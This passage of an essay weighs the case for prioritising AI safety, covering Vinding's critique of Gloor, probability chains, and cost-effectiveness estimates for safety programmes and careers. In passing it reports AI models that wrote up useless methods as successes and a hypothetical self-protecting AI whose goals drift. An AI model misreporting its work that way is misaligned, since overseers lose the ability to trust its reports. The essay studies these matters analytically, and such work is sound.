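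Vinding later separates this from the question of speed, because growth could be very fast and still involve a whole economy of machines that improve together. He agrees with the economist Robin Hanson, who argued for this kind of economy-wide improvement in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk.

The market at the end of 2026 looks more like Hanson's picture. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the ten best models on a widely used index as of 1 September. The top four are closed, which means only their developers have the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The next four are open, which means anyone can usually download the weights. Mozilla puts the open models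 about four months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The gap may grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

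A lag of a few months may also matter more in future. If research at the leading company speeds up tenfold, a four-month lead would amount to more than three years of progress at the old pace. Rivals with similar tools would speed up too, but a company that kept its best AI for internal use could pull away. But a lead can also be lost through theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher trained in the near future, and perhaps the model itself.

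The number of developers can also understate how concentrated AI is. Thousands of companies may use copies of the same model, and if training has left a flaw in its goals, every copy has the flaw. But the copies would have to coordinate to act as one power, and a shared flaw doesn't guarantee that they would.

So the assumption is false today, and it is uncertain whether it will become true. Much of the case for AI risk does not depend on it. Misuse becomes harder to prevent when many groups have powerful models, and people could lose control to many AI systems as well as to one. The assumption matters more when choosing what to work on. Gloor's essay favors work on AI partly because influencing one system might influence everything, but Vinding replies that we would first have to guess which system. If four developers are equally likely to lead and a project helps only one of them, the project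 has a quarter of the value it would have if that developer were certain to lead. Research that every developer can use avoids this loss, as do laws and widely held values, which Vinding suggests could influence many AI systems at once.

### Its goals will stay fixed for ages

The claim that AI is the most stable way to influence the future depends on AI systems having goals that last. Vinding doubts that engineers could build a highly capable system that serves one supreme goal. The standard example is a chess-playing robot that gathers resources and protects itself so that it can keep playing good chess. To do this, it would need a huge range of faculties, each with its own aims. Vinding suggests that some of these aims might eventually override the original goal, especially if playing chess threatened the system's survival. Humans also have competing drives, and their ultimate goals are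 just the drives that usually prevail.

Competition could also change an AI's goals from outside. Vinding cites Hanson's argument that values would drift even among AIs that try to protect them. Vinding also objects to the idea that researchers must get an AI's goals right on the "first try", arguing that any very capable system will follow many slightly weaker ones that people have already tested.

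A defender of Gloor can point out that software, unlike a person, a dynasty or a government, can keep an exact record of its original instructions, compare each new version with that record, and restore an old copy when something goes wrong. But the record preserves only words or numbers, which the system still has to interpret in situations nobody foresaw. The US Constitution has kept most of its text for more than two centuries, while judges have greatly changed what it means in practice.

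Partial stability would still be useful, but much less so than perfect stability. The good law in the earlier example loses a tenth of its remaining benefit each century, so its total benefit is ten times that of the first century. If a rule in an AI's goals loses only 1% a century, its total is about a hundred times the first century's benefit. That makes the rule ten times as good as the law, while perfectly fixed goals would be a thousand times as good over a million years.

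Nobody has shown that an AI's goals could last that long. AI risk could still be the highest priority without this assumption, because the worst outcomes don't require it. An AI that killed everyone and changed its goals a century later would still have done permanent harm. But without the assumption, AI is no longer a special way to influence the long-term future, so preventing extinction by AI would have to be weighed against preventing extinction by a pandemic on probability and cost.

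### The stakes exceed those of human-led expansion

Gloor holds that the stakes are highest when superintelligent AI settles space. Vinding replies to each of Gloor's scenarios of vast suffering that people with advanced tools could cause it too. They could settle space, for example in a growth race between the United States and China that continues beyond Earth, and they could create suffering workers, run cruel simulations or fight wars across enormous distances. Vinding sees no obvious reason why a rogue AI would have much faster spaceships, and argues that even if it got a head start, AI-led and human-led expansion would approach the same physical limits fairly soon on a cosmic timescale. Vinding also thinks that human-led expansion is much more likely.

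One possible reply is that people who settled galaxies would rely on AI to do it, so Vinding's alternative is an AI future under Gloor's broad definition. But if human-led expansion counts as an AI future, then work on human values and politics counts as preparing for one, and the argument no longer favours anything that most people would call AI safety work.

A better reply is that the quality of each kind of expansion matters as well as its size. Suppose a human-led expansion and one by unfeeling machines would settle the same number of galaxies. Someone who values flourishing might give each human-led galaxy a value of 1 and each machine galaxy 0, so keeping humans in control would gain the full value of every galaxy. An altruist who cares only about preventing suffering might give each human-led galaxy −0.1, because some misery would accompany the happiness, and each machine galaxy 0.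 That altruist has no reason to prefer human control in this case and may even prefer the machines.

Vinding also argues that many of the most prominent people in AI safety have held values that make it important for humans to survive and stay in control, so their view that AI safety matters most is weaker evidence for someone with different values.

Some altruists therefore need the assumption more than others do. People who want a flourishing future can put AI first even if they accept that human-led expansion would be just as large. For Vinding, whose priority is reducing suffering, the comparison favours things that would help no matter who settles space, such as concern for suffering and for a wider range of sentient beings. An argument about the deaths of people alive today doesn't need the assumption.

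### Direct work on AI is the best lever

Even if AI matters most, the best work may not concern AI directly. Vinding says that religions and political ideologies, such as Islam, Christianity, communism and liberalism, seem to have shaped history at least as much as technologies have. Ideas are hard to influence on a large scale, but so is technology, and influencing ideas may be the best way to influence how people use technology. Vinding later adds that diplomatic relations and collective knowledge could also decide how AI turns out, and that work on such factors is among the most promising available.

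Vinding also expects other people to do much of the direct work. Programmers already spend their time getting software to do what they intend, and companies want products that obey their customers. The value of an altruist's extra effort therefore depends on how much it adds to this work.

Companies have a strong incentive to make AI that appears to work, which isn't quite the same as an incentive to make AI that does work. The models in the Epoch experiment wrote up useless methods as successes, and Owen and Bye had to examine the work closely to discover this. A company that sells such a model will want to fix the problem if customers notice. It has less reason to fix flaws that only appear once a system is too powerful to correct, or harms to people who are not its customers. This supports the view that companies will leave important work undone, but it is little help in estimating how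 much of that work another million dollars would accomplish.

The other main argument for direct work is that changing a society's values can take decades, while a superhuman AI researcher may arrive much sooner. But Mowshowitz warns against both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that assume the crucial events will happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't. That favours a mixture of direct work and broader preparation, with the proportions depending on how likely one thinks very fast change is.

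The claim about the next dollar depends most on this assumption, and general arguments about AI support it least. Someone can drop it and still call AI the most important problem, much as Gloor does by leaving open the choice between targeted and broad work. But anyone who claims that the next dollar should go to a particular kind of AI safety work has to show what that work achieves.

### Eight steps multiplied

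At the end of the 2018 essay, Vinding combines the doubts in one calculation. It treats Gloor's argument as a chain of eight steps and gives each step a probability on the condition that all the earlier steps hold. The product is the probability that the whole chain holds. Vinding suggests one set of numbers for Gloor and gives another for Vinding's own view:

| Step | Gloor | Vinding |
|---|---|---|
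| 1 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.4 |
| All eight multiplied | about 0.77 | about 0.00000004 |

Vinding calls the individual numbers more or less random and offers them only as an illustration, but thinks their general range reflects Vinding's and Gloor's views. Vinding doesn't say which step each number belongs to. The numbers for Gloor are Vinding's guess and probably overstate Gloor's confidence. Gloor thought a slower transition was just as worth preparing for as a rapid one, so the chain need not include a step about speed.

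The two results differ by a factor of about twenty million, but the difference at each step averages only about eightfold. Gloor's column has the same product as eight steps at 97% each, and Vinding's the same as eight steps at 12%. Because the gap is spread over eight steps, new evidence about one of them changes Vinding's result very little in absolute terms. If one of the 0.1s stands for rapid change, and the events of 2026 raise it to 0.7, the product is still less than one in three million.

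For people somewhere between the two, Vinding calculates that a probability of 0.5 at every step gives an overall probability of about 0.004, and 0.75 gives about 0.1. Vinding concludes that even someone much closer to Gloor's view shouldn't let these scenarios dominate all the others.

A standard reply to calculations like this is that they commit the multiple-stage fallacy, which is to divide an outcome into many stages, give each a reasonable-looking probability, and trust the tiny number that results. Someone who never assigns a step more than 90% will get at most 43% for an argument with eight steps and 12% for one with twenty, even if every step is practically certain. The answer then depends on how finely someone has divided the argument. The same method would make a good outcome look improbable too, if one divided it into eight stages in which developers notice a dangerous flaw, understand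 it, fix it, persuade their competitors to do the same, and so on.

The steps may also depend on each other. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is the kind of technology for which each of the eight steps has a 95% chance of holding, and a 50% chance that it is the kind for which each has only a 5% chance. Considered separately, every step then has a 50% chance, and multiplying eight of those gives 0.004. But the true probability that all eight hold is about 0.33:

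0.5 × 0.95⁸ + 0.5 × 0.05⁸ ≈ 0.33

The first calculation is wrong because it still uses 50% after the first step. If that step holds, we are probably in the world where the others hold too, which raises the chance of the second step to about 90%. Speed and concentration may be related in this way, since very fast progress would make it easier for one developer to get far ahead of the rest.

Vinding's formula already allows for dependence between the steps, because it uses the probability of each step given the earlier ones. But someone filling it in can easily consider a claim alone, find it doubtful, and write down 0.1 without first imagining a world in which all the earlier steps have come true. It is hard to tell whether Vinding made that mistake without knowing which claims the numbers describe. A defender of Vinding could say that some of the steps might remain improbable even in such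 a world. For example, rapid progress in AI doesn't obviously make it easier to build a mind with one permanent goal.

The chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. If AI could cause a catastrophe in three independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 27%. Vinding acknowledges that the probability that Gloor's argument is correct is not strictly the same as the probability that the scenario happens. But the routes don't all call for the same work. Research on keeping an AI's goals stable would not help against a terrorist with an AI-designed virus or a general with an obedient robot army, though both are reasons to worry about AI.

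### What a one in ten chance could justify

People often have good reason to act on probabilities even lower than 0.1. Most homeowners who buy fire insurance, for example, will never have a serious fire. Work aimed at an unlikely scenario can still have a high expected value if it would do enough good in that scenario. Suppose an hour of AI work does nothing unless Gloor's scenario happens, while an hour of other work is certain to do one unit of good. The table shows how much good the hour of AI work would have to do in that scenario to break even.

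| Probability at each step | Probability of the scenario | Units of good needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Vinding's numbers for Gloor | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | about 250 |
| Vinding's own numbers | 0.00000004 | about 25 million |

A requirement of ten units is not very demanding if the scenario would decide the fate of everyone alive, let alone of billions of years of future life. Even a requirement of 250 might be met. So people who think the chain has a one in ten chance can't dismiss the priority just because the scenario is unlikely. At 25 million, the case depends on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge benefit, which many people distrust for reasons unrelated to AI.

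However, the units in the last column measure what an hour of work changes, not how much is at stake. If a catastrophe would destroy a billion units of value, an hour of work has to lower its probability within the scenario by one in a hundred million to do ten units of good. If it lowers the probability by only one in ten billion, it does a tenth of a unit, and after multiplying by 0.1 the AI work is a hundred times worse than the alternative. The eight-step chain doesn't show which of these figures is closer to the truth, unless one of Vinding's steps already covered what altruists can achieve. In that case, discounting again for low tractability would count the same doubt twice.

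The alternative should be assessed in the same way as AI work. Few projects are certain to do good, but some might help across a wide range of futures. Vinding argues that such projects could have a higher expected value than influencing a few futures with much greater stakes. If a project helps in 80% of futures and does 15 units of good in each, its expected value is 12. AI work that helps in only 10% of futures would have to do more than 120 units of good in each to exceed that. The threshold is lower if the AI work is also useful when Gloor's scenario doesn't happen, and higher if the work could do harm, for example by speeding up the technology it was meant to make safe.

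## How cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety are built

Whether AI work can meet a threshold like that depends on how much good a given amount of money or time does. A full estimate has four inputs:

good per dollar = chance of catastrophe × fraction of that chance the spending removes × value of avoiding the catastrophe ÷ cost

This formula credits a project with all the work it funds, including work that would have happened anyway. If a charity hires a researcher whom another funder was about to hire for the same job, the research hardly changes. Careful estimators therefore also multiply the result by the share of the work that would not otherwise have happened.

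Suppose a programme costs $10 million. Its supporters think there is a 5% chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive, that the programme's work removes one hundred-thousandth of that chance, and that half of the work would have happened without them. In expectation, the programme saves 2,000 lives:

0.05 × 0.00001 × 8,000,000,000 × 0.5 = 2,000

That is $5,000 per life. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that its top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500, so the invented programme is about as cost-effective as they are. The table shows the cost per life when one input changes tenfold and the others stay the same.

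| Input | Starting value | Cost per life if ten times lower | Cost per life if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 5% | $50,000 | $500 |
| Fraction of it removed | 0.001% | $50,000 | $500 |
| Lives at stake | 8 billion | $50,000 | $500 |
| Share that would not have happened anyway | 50% | $50,000 | $2,500 at best, because the share can't exceed 100% |
| Cost | $10 million | $500 | $50,000 |

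The formula multiplies and divides its inputs, so doubling any one of them roughly doubles or halves the result. The inputs that matter most are therefore those that could be wrong by the largest factor. An accountant can check the cost, but forecasters' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of ten or more. Nobody has measured the fraction of the risk that the work removes. It could easily be a hundred times higher or lower than a reasonable-looking guess, and it is negative if the work does harm. The value of avoiding the catastrophe depends mostly on whether future generations count, and is enormously larger if they do.

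Uncertainty about an input also tends to raise the estimate. If the fraction of the risk removed is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 100,000 or one in 10,000, its average is 3.7 in 100,000, almost four times the middle value. The most optimistic value accounts for 90% of that average.

People fill in the formula in three main ways. They guess how much a whole budget lowers the risk (top-down estimates), count intermediate products such as years of research (bottom-up estimates), or value one extra worker (career estimates).

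### Starting from a whole budget

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) makes a top-down estimate for the entire AI safety community. It assumes that 300 to 10,000 people have worked in the field for three to seven years, at $70,000 to $150,000 a year each, and that together they have lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. These inputs are old, because NunoSempere wrote the piece for the charity adviser SoGive a few years before publishing it more widely.

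With values from those ranges, 2,000 people working for five years at $100,000 a year each would cost $1 billion. If they lowered the risk by 0.2 percentage points, each 0.01-point reduction would cost $50 million. When all the inputs vary, NunoSempere's estimates run from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per 0.01 points, an almost 700-fold range. Even the highest estimate is below the $4 billion that the same reduction costs in the invented programme above.

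SoGive's editor questioned all four inputs, and three of the four suggested changes would make the work look cheaper. NunoSempere's main doubt is whether the community has done good at all. Drawing attention to AI's power may have encouraged people to build it, and NunoSempere notes that the rationality community, which overlaps with AI safety, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimate models only benefits, so it omits this possible harm.

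The result is the price of a reduction in risk, which NunoSempere thinks people have often confused with the reduction's worth. Earlier answers about how much to pay for a 0.01-point reduction ranged from $100 million to more than $70 billion, partly because of this confusion. Someone who would get $6,000 of value from good headphones has no reason to pay that much when excellent ones cost less than $500. Donors can compare two AI projects on the price of reducing risk alone, but to choose between AI work and malaria nets they need to know how much good a reduction in risk does.

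The same kind of reasoning can compare branches of the field. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, starts from a guess that an AI aligned with humans has an 80% chance of being good for animals and a 20% chance of being bad for them. Work on preventing the bad outcome receives much less than 20% as much funding as AI safety. If cost-effectiveness is inversely proportional to the money already invested, the next dollar does more good on the animal problem. If that problem had 1% as much funding as AI safety, the next dollar would do about twenty times as much good there. The advantage shrinks if the first few million dollars in a new field mostly pay for learning what to do.

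### Healthy years per $1,000

Most top-down estimates leave out the chance that a project fails completely. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, included that chance in a tool that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. The tool reports disability-adjusted life-years averted per $1,000 spent, and averting one is roughly equivalent to adding a year of healthy life. Users enter a range of values for each input. The tool then runs 150,000 simulations, each using random values from those ranges and a random outcome in which the project succeeds, does nothing or backfires, and averages the results.

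Under the model's default settings, an AI misalignment project costing $8 billion to $28 billion had a 97.3% chance of having no effect on the risk. Any effect it did have was 70% likely to be good. The project averaged 154 healthy years per $1,000, compared with 21 for a health project that just meets GiveWell's standard. Yet it made no difference in more than 99.6% of the runs, because even a project that lowers the risk matters only if it prevents a catastrophe.

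Rethink Priorities doesn't intend the tool to settle which cause is best. By default, the tool ignores effects more than a thousand years away. In Rethink Priorities' own tests with a longer future, the average estimate for existential risk work could be positive in one set of 150,000 runs and negative in the next, and it stabilized only after billions of runs. A few runs in which humanity survives for a very long time and spreads quickly through space determine almost the whole result.

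The tool also draws each input independently of the others. If projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would have spread fastest, the true expected value might be hugely negative, and the tool's estimate would not reflect this.

Researchers at the organisation also estimated the value of reducing risk by various amounts, counting only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. They invented twelve scenarios for a $100 million project. In one cautious scenario, spending lowers the risk by an expected 0.002 percentage points per $1 billion, and $1,000 buys 13 healthy years. In a more hopeful one, the reduction is 0.072 points and $1,000 buys 844 healthy years. They estimated that $1,000 spent on malaria nets buys 19. AI work could therefore look somewhat worse than malaria nets or more than forty times better, depending on which description of an untested project is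 used.

Unit conversions are also easy to get wrong. NunoSempere quotes a Rethink Priorities default of a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion, and converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per 0.01 percentage points. The correct cost is $133 million to $333 million, more than eighty times as much, because 0.6 percentage points contains sixty steps of 0.01.

### Counting research years

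Bottom-up estimates start with things people can count, such as participants and hours. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses a unit called the quality-adjusted research year. This is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

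Compared with an hour of a scientist's time, an hour of a professor's time counts ten times as much, and an hour of an engineer's or PhD student's time counts a tenth as much. Research on trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness. Work that the Center considers to have little relevance to safety counts as zero.

In the simplest version of the model, a $100,000 programme serves 100 scientists who would each spend a sixty-year career on irrelevant topics without it. The programme gives each scientist a 1% chance of working on adversarial robustness instead. Each therefore contributes 0.6 research years in expectation, so the programme produces 60 research years, or 600 per $1 million.

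The model subtracts the work participants would have done without the programme. This makes a large difference for the Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition. The Center guessed that half of the research by the scientists, professors and PhD students who entered was already on relevant trojan problems, and that the rest was on topics with a hundredth of the value, for an average relevance of 5.05. After the competition, 2% of their research moves to trojans and the average rises to 5.15. The model credits the competition only with this 0.1 increase and the work on the entries themselves.

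*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies the same method to students. It covers a summer course, a university group, stipends for undergraduates and the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students that had aims beyond AI safety. Both analyses also estimate the effect of paying a very capable person to work on trojans.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
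|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at a major AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
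| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social event ranks first by a wide margin. Its cost and attendance alone give 34,000 research years per $1 million. Weighting people by their roles raises this to 77,000, because many professors attended. Weighting by topic raises it to 394,000. The figure falls to 29,000 after the model adjusts for changes in productivity, people leaving AI, and the lower value it gives to later research.

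That last drop comes mainly from a rule that research loses 20% of its value for each year until it is done. At that rate, a year of research done eight years from now counts for only 17% as much as a year of research done now. The rule lowers the estimates for student programmes most, because their participants may take years to start doing research. The Center for AI Safety justifies the rule by arguing that early researchers have more influence on a young field. It acknowledges that others would value later research more, because researchers will then have more advanced models to study.

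The social event cost about $15 per person, so about 350 people attended. The model credits each of them with more than 0.4 research years, which is hard to believe because the attendance figure is a very rough estimate of how many people stayed for more than five minutes. A funder also could not spend $1 million on such events and expect 29,000 research years, since the number of major conferences and people to invite is limited. The Center accepts that social events are much harder to scale up than workshops or prizes.

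The Center for AI Safety calls its assumptions "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone", and says it chose most of them after "a short moment of thought". To estimate how much a programme changed people's research, it asked practitioners what they believed and adjusted their answers to make them consistent. It says this isn't a robust method for such an important input, and recommends comparing participants' research records with those of similar people who did not take part. Plausible disagreements about which topics are relevant could change the results more than a thousandfold.

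### Counting minutes of video

An estimate can count something other than research. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) started with videos because the data were easy to collect. They multiplied the minutes people spent watching each channel by three weights. The first is for the audience, where a random person anywhere in the world counts as 1. The second is for how well the videos convey an important message, where the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, counts as 1. The third is for how closely the message matches what the evaluator would most like viewers to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1.

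Good channels produced about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage to watch videos would buy only ten minutes per dollar, before any adjustment and excluding the cost of making the videos. Part of the gap comes from the weights, such as the audience weight of 12 for Miles.

The channels' owners could check these figures, and some disagreed. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips on TikTok, calculated a score of 389 for his channel, while Abramovitch and Austin had given it 18. He said that they had underestimated the time people spent watching his clips about tenfold and had listed his costs as $24,000, though he had worked only four weeks on his grant, at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch defended the higher cost because it included earlier weeks when Trazzi had worked unpaid. Including those weeks seems right for judging what the clips cost society, but a donor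 may care more about what the next grant would buy.

The choice of unit also affects the ranking. When Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar instead of minutes, Trazzi's TikTok channel came first, with 217 views per dollar against 36 for the next best. Minutes are the better unit if people need a long explanation before they change careers, and views are better if most of the benefit comes from hearing about the problem for the first time. The data don't show which is true, because they cover only what people watched and not what they did afterwards. Abramovitch and Austin also measured average cost-effectiveness, though they recognise that a funder would want to know the effect of the next dollar.

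### The missing link to risk

Most bottom-up estimates measure results in units such as research years or minutes of video. They don't estimate the second input of the formula, the fraction of the risk that the spending removes. To complete the calculation, someone has to guess how much each unit reduces the risk.

The university student group, for example, produces 140 research years per $1 million. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% and 10,000 research years would remove one hundredth of that risk. Lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points then takes 2,000 research years and costs about $14 million. If removing one hundredth of the risk takes a million research years instead, the same 0.01-point reduction costs about $1.4 billion. The details about professors and discount rates don't help determine which number of research years is right.

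It is reasonable for an estimate to stop at an intermediate outcome such as research years, because people can find out whether a student became a researcher but can't observe a tiny change in the chance of a catastrophe. A shared unit can also help a funder choose between similar projects, since converting it into risk reduction at any constant rate leaves their order unchanged. It doesn't help the funder compare projects measured in different units. At the estimated rates, $1 million buys either 340 research years through undergraduate stipends or at least 150 million adjusted minutes of video, and neither model provides a way to tell which is better. Austin was more confident in the ranking of the channels than in the value of an adjusted minute.

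One alternative is to forecast events closer to the final goal. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* compares 18 AI safety funding proposals that were open on 31 July 2026. It considers each proposal with no donation, a partial donation and the full amount. The no-donation case corrects for what would have happened anyway. For ControlAI, which campaigns for controls on AI, the forecast concerns members of parliament who publicly sign its statement. For Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI models, it concerns AI companies or government institutes that report using those tools in official evaluations.

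Even these outcomes can miss a project's influence. The forecasting company FutureSearch thought the main obstacle for Transluce was publicity, because many organisations already use its tools privately but seldom name their suppliers in official reports. A low forecast might therefore reflect reporting habits more than a lack of influence. The method also leaves out projects that don't suit its outcomes, including community spaces and some efforts to raise awareness.

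### Valuing one more worker

Career estimates have to include the link to risk, because they compare a job in AI safety with something as different as giving money to a health charity. In April 2026, a first-year university student who was choosing between AI safety and starting a business to fund donations published a detailed example. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, set out to use cautious inputs throughout:

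- The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%.
- The student graduates in 2029 and has about 3.6 years to work before AGI arrives. After allowing for inexperience, this produces 1.7 adjusted years of research, compared with about 15,000 for the whole field.
- Each doubling of the field's total research removes 5% of the risk.
- If the student chose another career, there is a 70% chance that the same work would get done.
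- About 90 billion lives are at stake, including future people, after allowing for the chances that civilisation recovers or that something else destroys it.
- Saving a life through GiveWell's top charities costs $4,000.

In a simplified calculation, adding 1.7 years to 15,000 is a tiny fraction of a doubling, so it removes about 0.0008% of the risk. Multiplying that by 0.75%, 90 billion lives and 30% gives about 1,700 lives, worth nearly $7 million at $4,000 each. Hazem's calculator has more components and gives $13.6 million for the whole career.

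It then reduces the value of donations to GiveWell's charities by about a quarter, because AI might have saved the same children anyway if it soon ends poverty, and they would still die young if it kills everyone. After this adjustment, someone would have to donate an average of $5.1 million a year to match the career.

In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, pointed out that Hazem had wrongly attributed the 0.75% figure to the group, whose published estimate, from 2022, was 25%. Hazem had also cited a January 2026 forecast by the group of when AGI would arrive, but the group's actual forecast dated from January 2023. Hazem had used the AI model Claude to find sources and could not say where 0.75% had come from. Hazem added a correction, warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

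Replacing 0.75% with 25% would multiply the career's value by about 33, to roughly $450 million. So the mistake made the case for AI safety look weaker, and the member who found it thought the rest of the calculation looked reasonable. But the 5% reduction per doubling has even less support. It came from a comment on an online forum, and Hazem says nobody has measured it.

The calculation also assumes that safety research can only help. In a reply, Dickens called this the biggest gap in the model, arguing that much past safety work did harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. Hazem suggested allowing for a 10% chance that each doubling of the field raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, which would reduce the expected benefit by only a fifth. A 50% chance would eliminate the expected benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky considered the possibility of doing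 harm the whole difficulty, and said that someone's work on AI could quite easily have a negative effect.

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, another career estimate from April 2026, gives a much wider range. Its low estimate is that a researcher saves one life per year of work. Its median estimate is one life every five minutes, or about 25,000 lives a year, which is as much good as donating £62.5 million annually. It divides the benefit of the whole field by the number of researchers, so these figures are averages, and one more researcher would probably achieve less. Hazem's rule about doublings allows for this, because each doubling requires twice as many extra years of research as the one before.

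### No GiveWell for AI safety

A donor interested in global health can compare charities using GiveWell's published estimates. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked for something similar, such as an estimate that giving $10 million to a particular organisation would lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points by 2035. Dickens replied that "there is no AI safety GiveWell". He thought nobody could produce such a figure with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He thought rough estimates were possible, but that readers would disagree widely about the inputs and that changing them would radically change the results. The only earlier public effort mentioned in the discussion was a set of models NunoSempere made around 2021.

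Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell and then on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, pointed to how fast AI changes. One study that GiveWell uses took eight years from start to publication, while an area of AI safety research can go in and out of fashion within a few years. Zabel also thought that fewer small and medium-sized donors would use the results, and that comparisons with GiveWell's charities raise hard philosophical questions, such as how many future beings matter morally.

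Other obstacles are social and would remain even if the estimates were much better. Austin said that AI safety is a close-knit field where opinions travel by word of mouth, so publishing criticism of an organisation takes thick skin. Large funders also have little to gain from publishing their analyses, since they will get their money either way. Longview Philanthropy, for example, uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, but smaller donors can't rely on that service.

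Public attempts to fill the gap are rare. *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* describes one. Its author spent about 20 hours on it and expected to write something quite different after 100 hours. Austin works at the funding platform Manifund. When asked in April 2026 whether Manifund had published anything more, Austin cited only the YouTube estimate and said that no others were on the way.

That month, *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced a public database of AI safety projects and a $1 million round of grants of $5,000 to $50,000 each. Brooks expects billions of dollars in new funding for the field and thinks it has too few people to assess where the money should go. A database would make projects easier to find, but donors would still need a way to compare the projects' effects.

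Neel Nanda, another participant in the 2025 discussion, suggested that evaluators state a set of assumptions about AI and estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve if those assumptions were true, instead of searching for a single ranking. Donors with different views could use different estimates, and they would at least know which assumptions they were relying on.

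## How large the risk is and how much extra work reduces it

Correcting one probability in Hazem's career estimate would have multiplied its result by 33. Published estimates of AI risk differ by far more than that. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from named researchers and business leaders, from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. Some of the spread comes from definitions, because one person may mean human extinction while another counts any permanent loss of human control, but much of it is real disagreement. There is even less evidence about how much extra work reduces the risk.

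### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figure for the risk comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The group wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research and, according to its *FAQ*, 2,778 took part. One version of the main question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

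The mean is three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Someone who has no idea which researcher is right should use the mean to calculate expected value, because it gives each researcher's answer equal weight. But the mean is sensitive to people who write 50% to mean that they don't know.

The wording also affected the answers. AI Impacts asked other respondents, chosen at random, about people's inability to control AI causing the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The 5% and 10% figures can't both be right, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Wording affects answers about dates even more. In the same survey, the median date for unaided machines that could outperform humans at every task was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods,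 reports that the median moved by more than 69 years when the question was about the full automation of labour.

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, but it has a good reply to the suspicion that worried researchers were more likely to answer. Its invitation did not mention risk, and the respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. A sample of volunteers can give very different answers. People who chose to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, although they answered more than two years later and their question was worded slightly differently.

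AI Impacts treats the numbers as rough estimates, but they do show that some people who work in AI are worried. The 5% figure reflects what researchers thought before most of the progress described earlier. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had still not published the results in October 2025.

### Forecasting panels

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions, have usually been less worried than specialists. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave about a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median specialist gave 12%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 attempt to resolve such disagreements among 22 forecasters and specialists. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical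 group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

These figures are history too. The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their answers from May and June 2026. The question was about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

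| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
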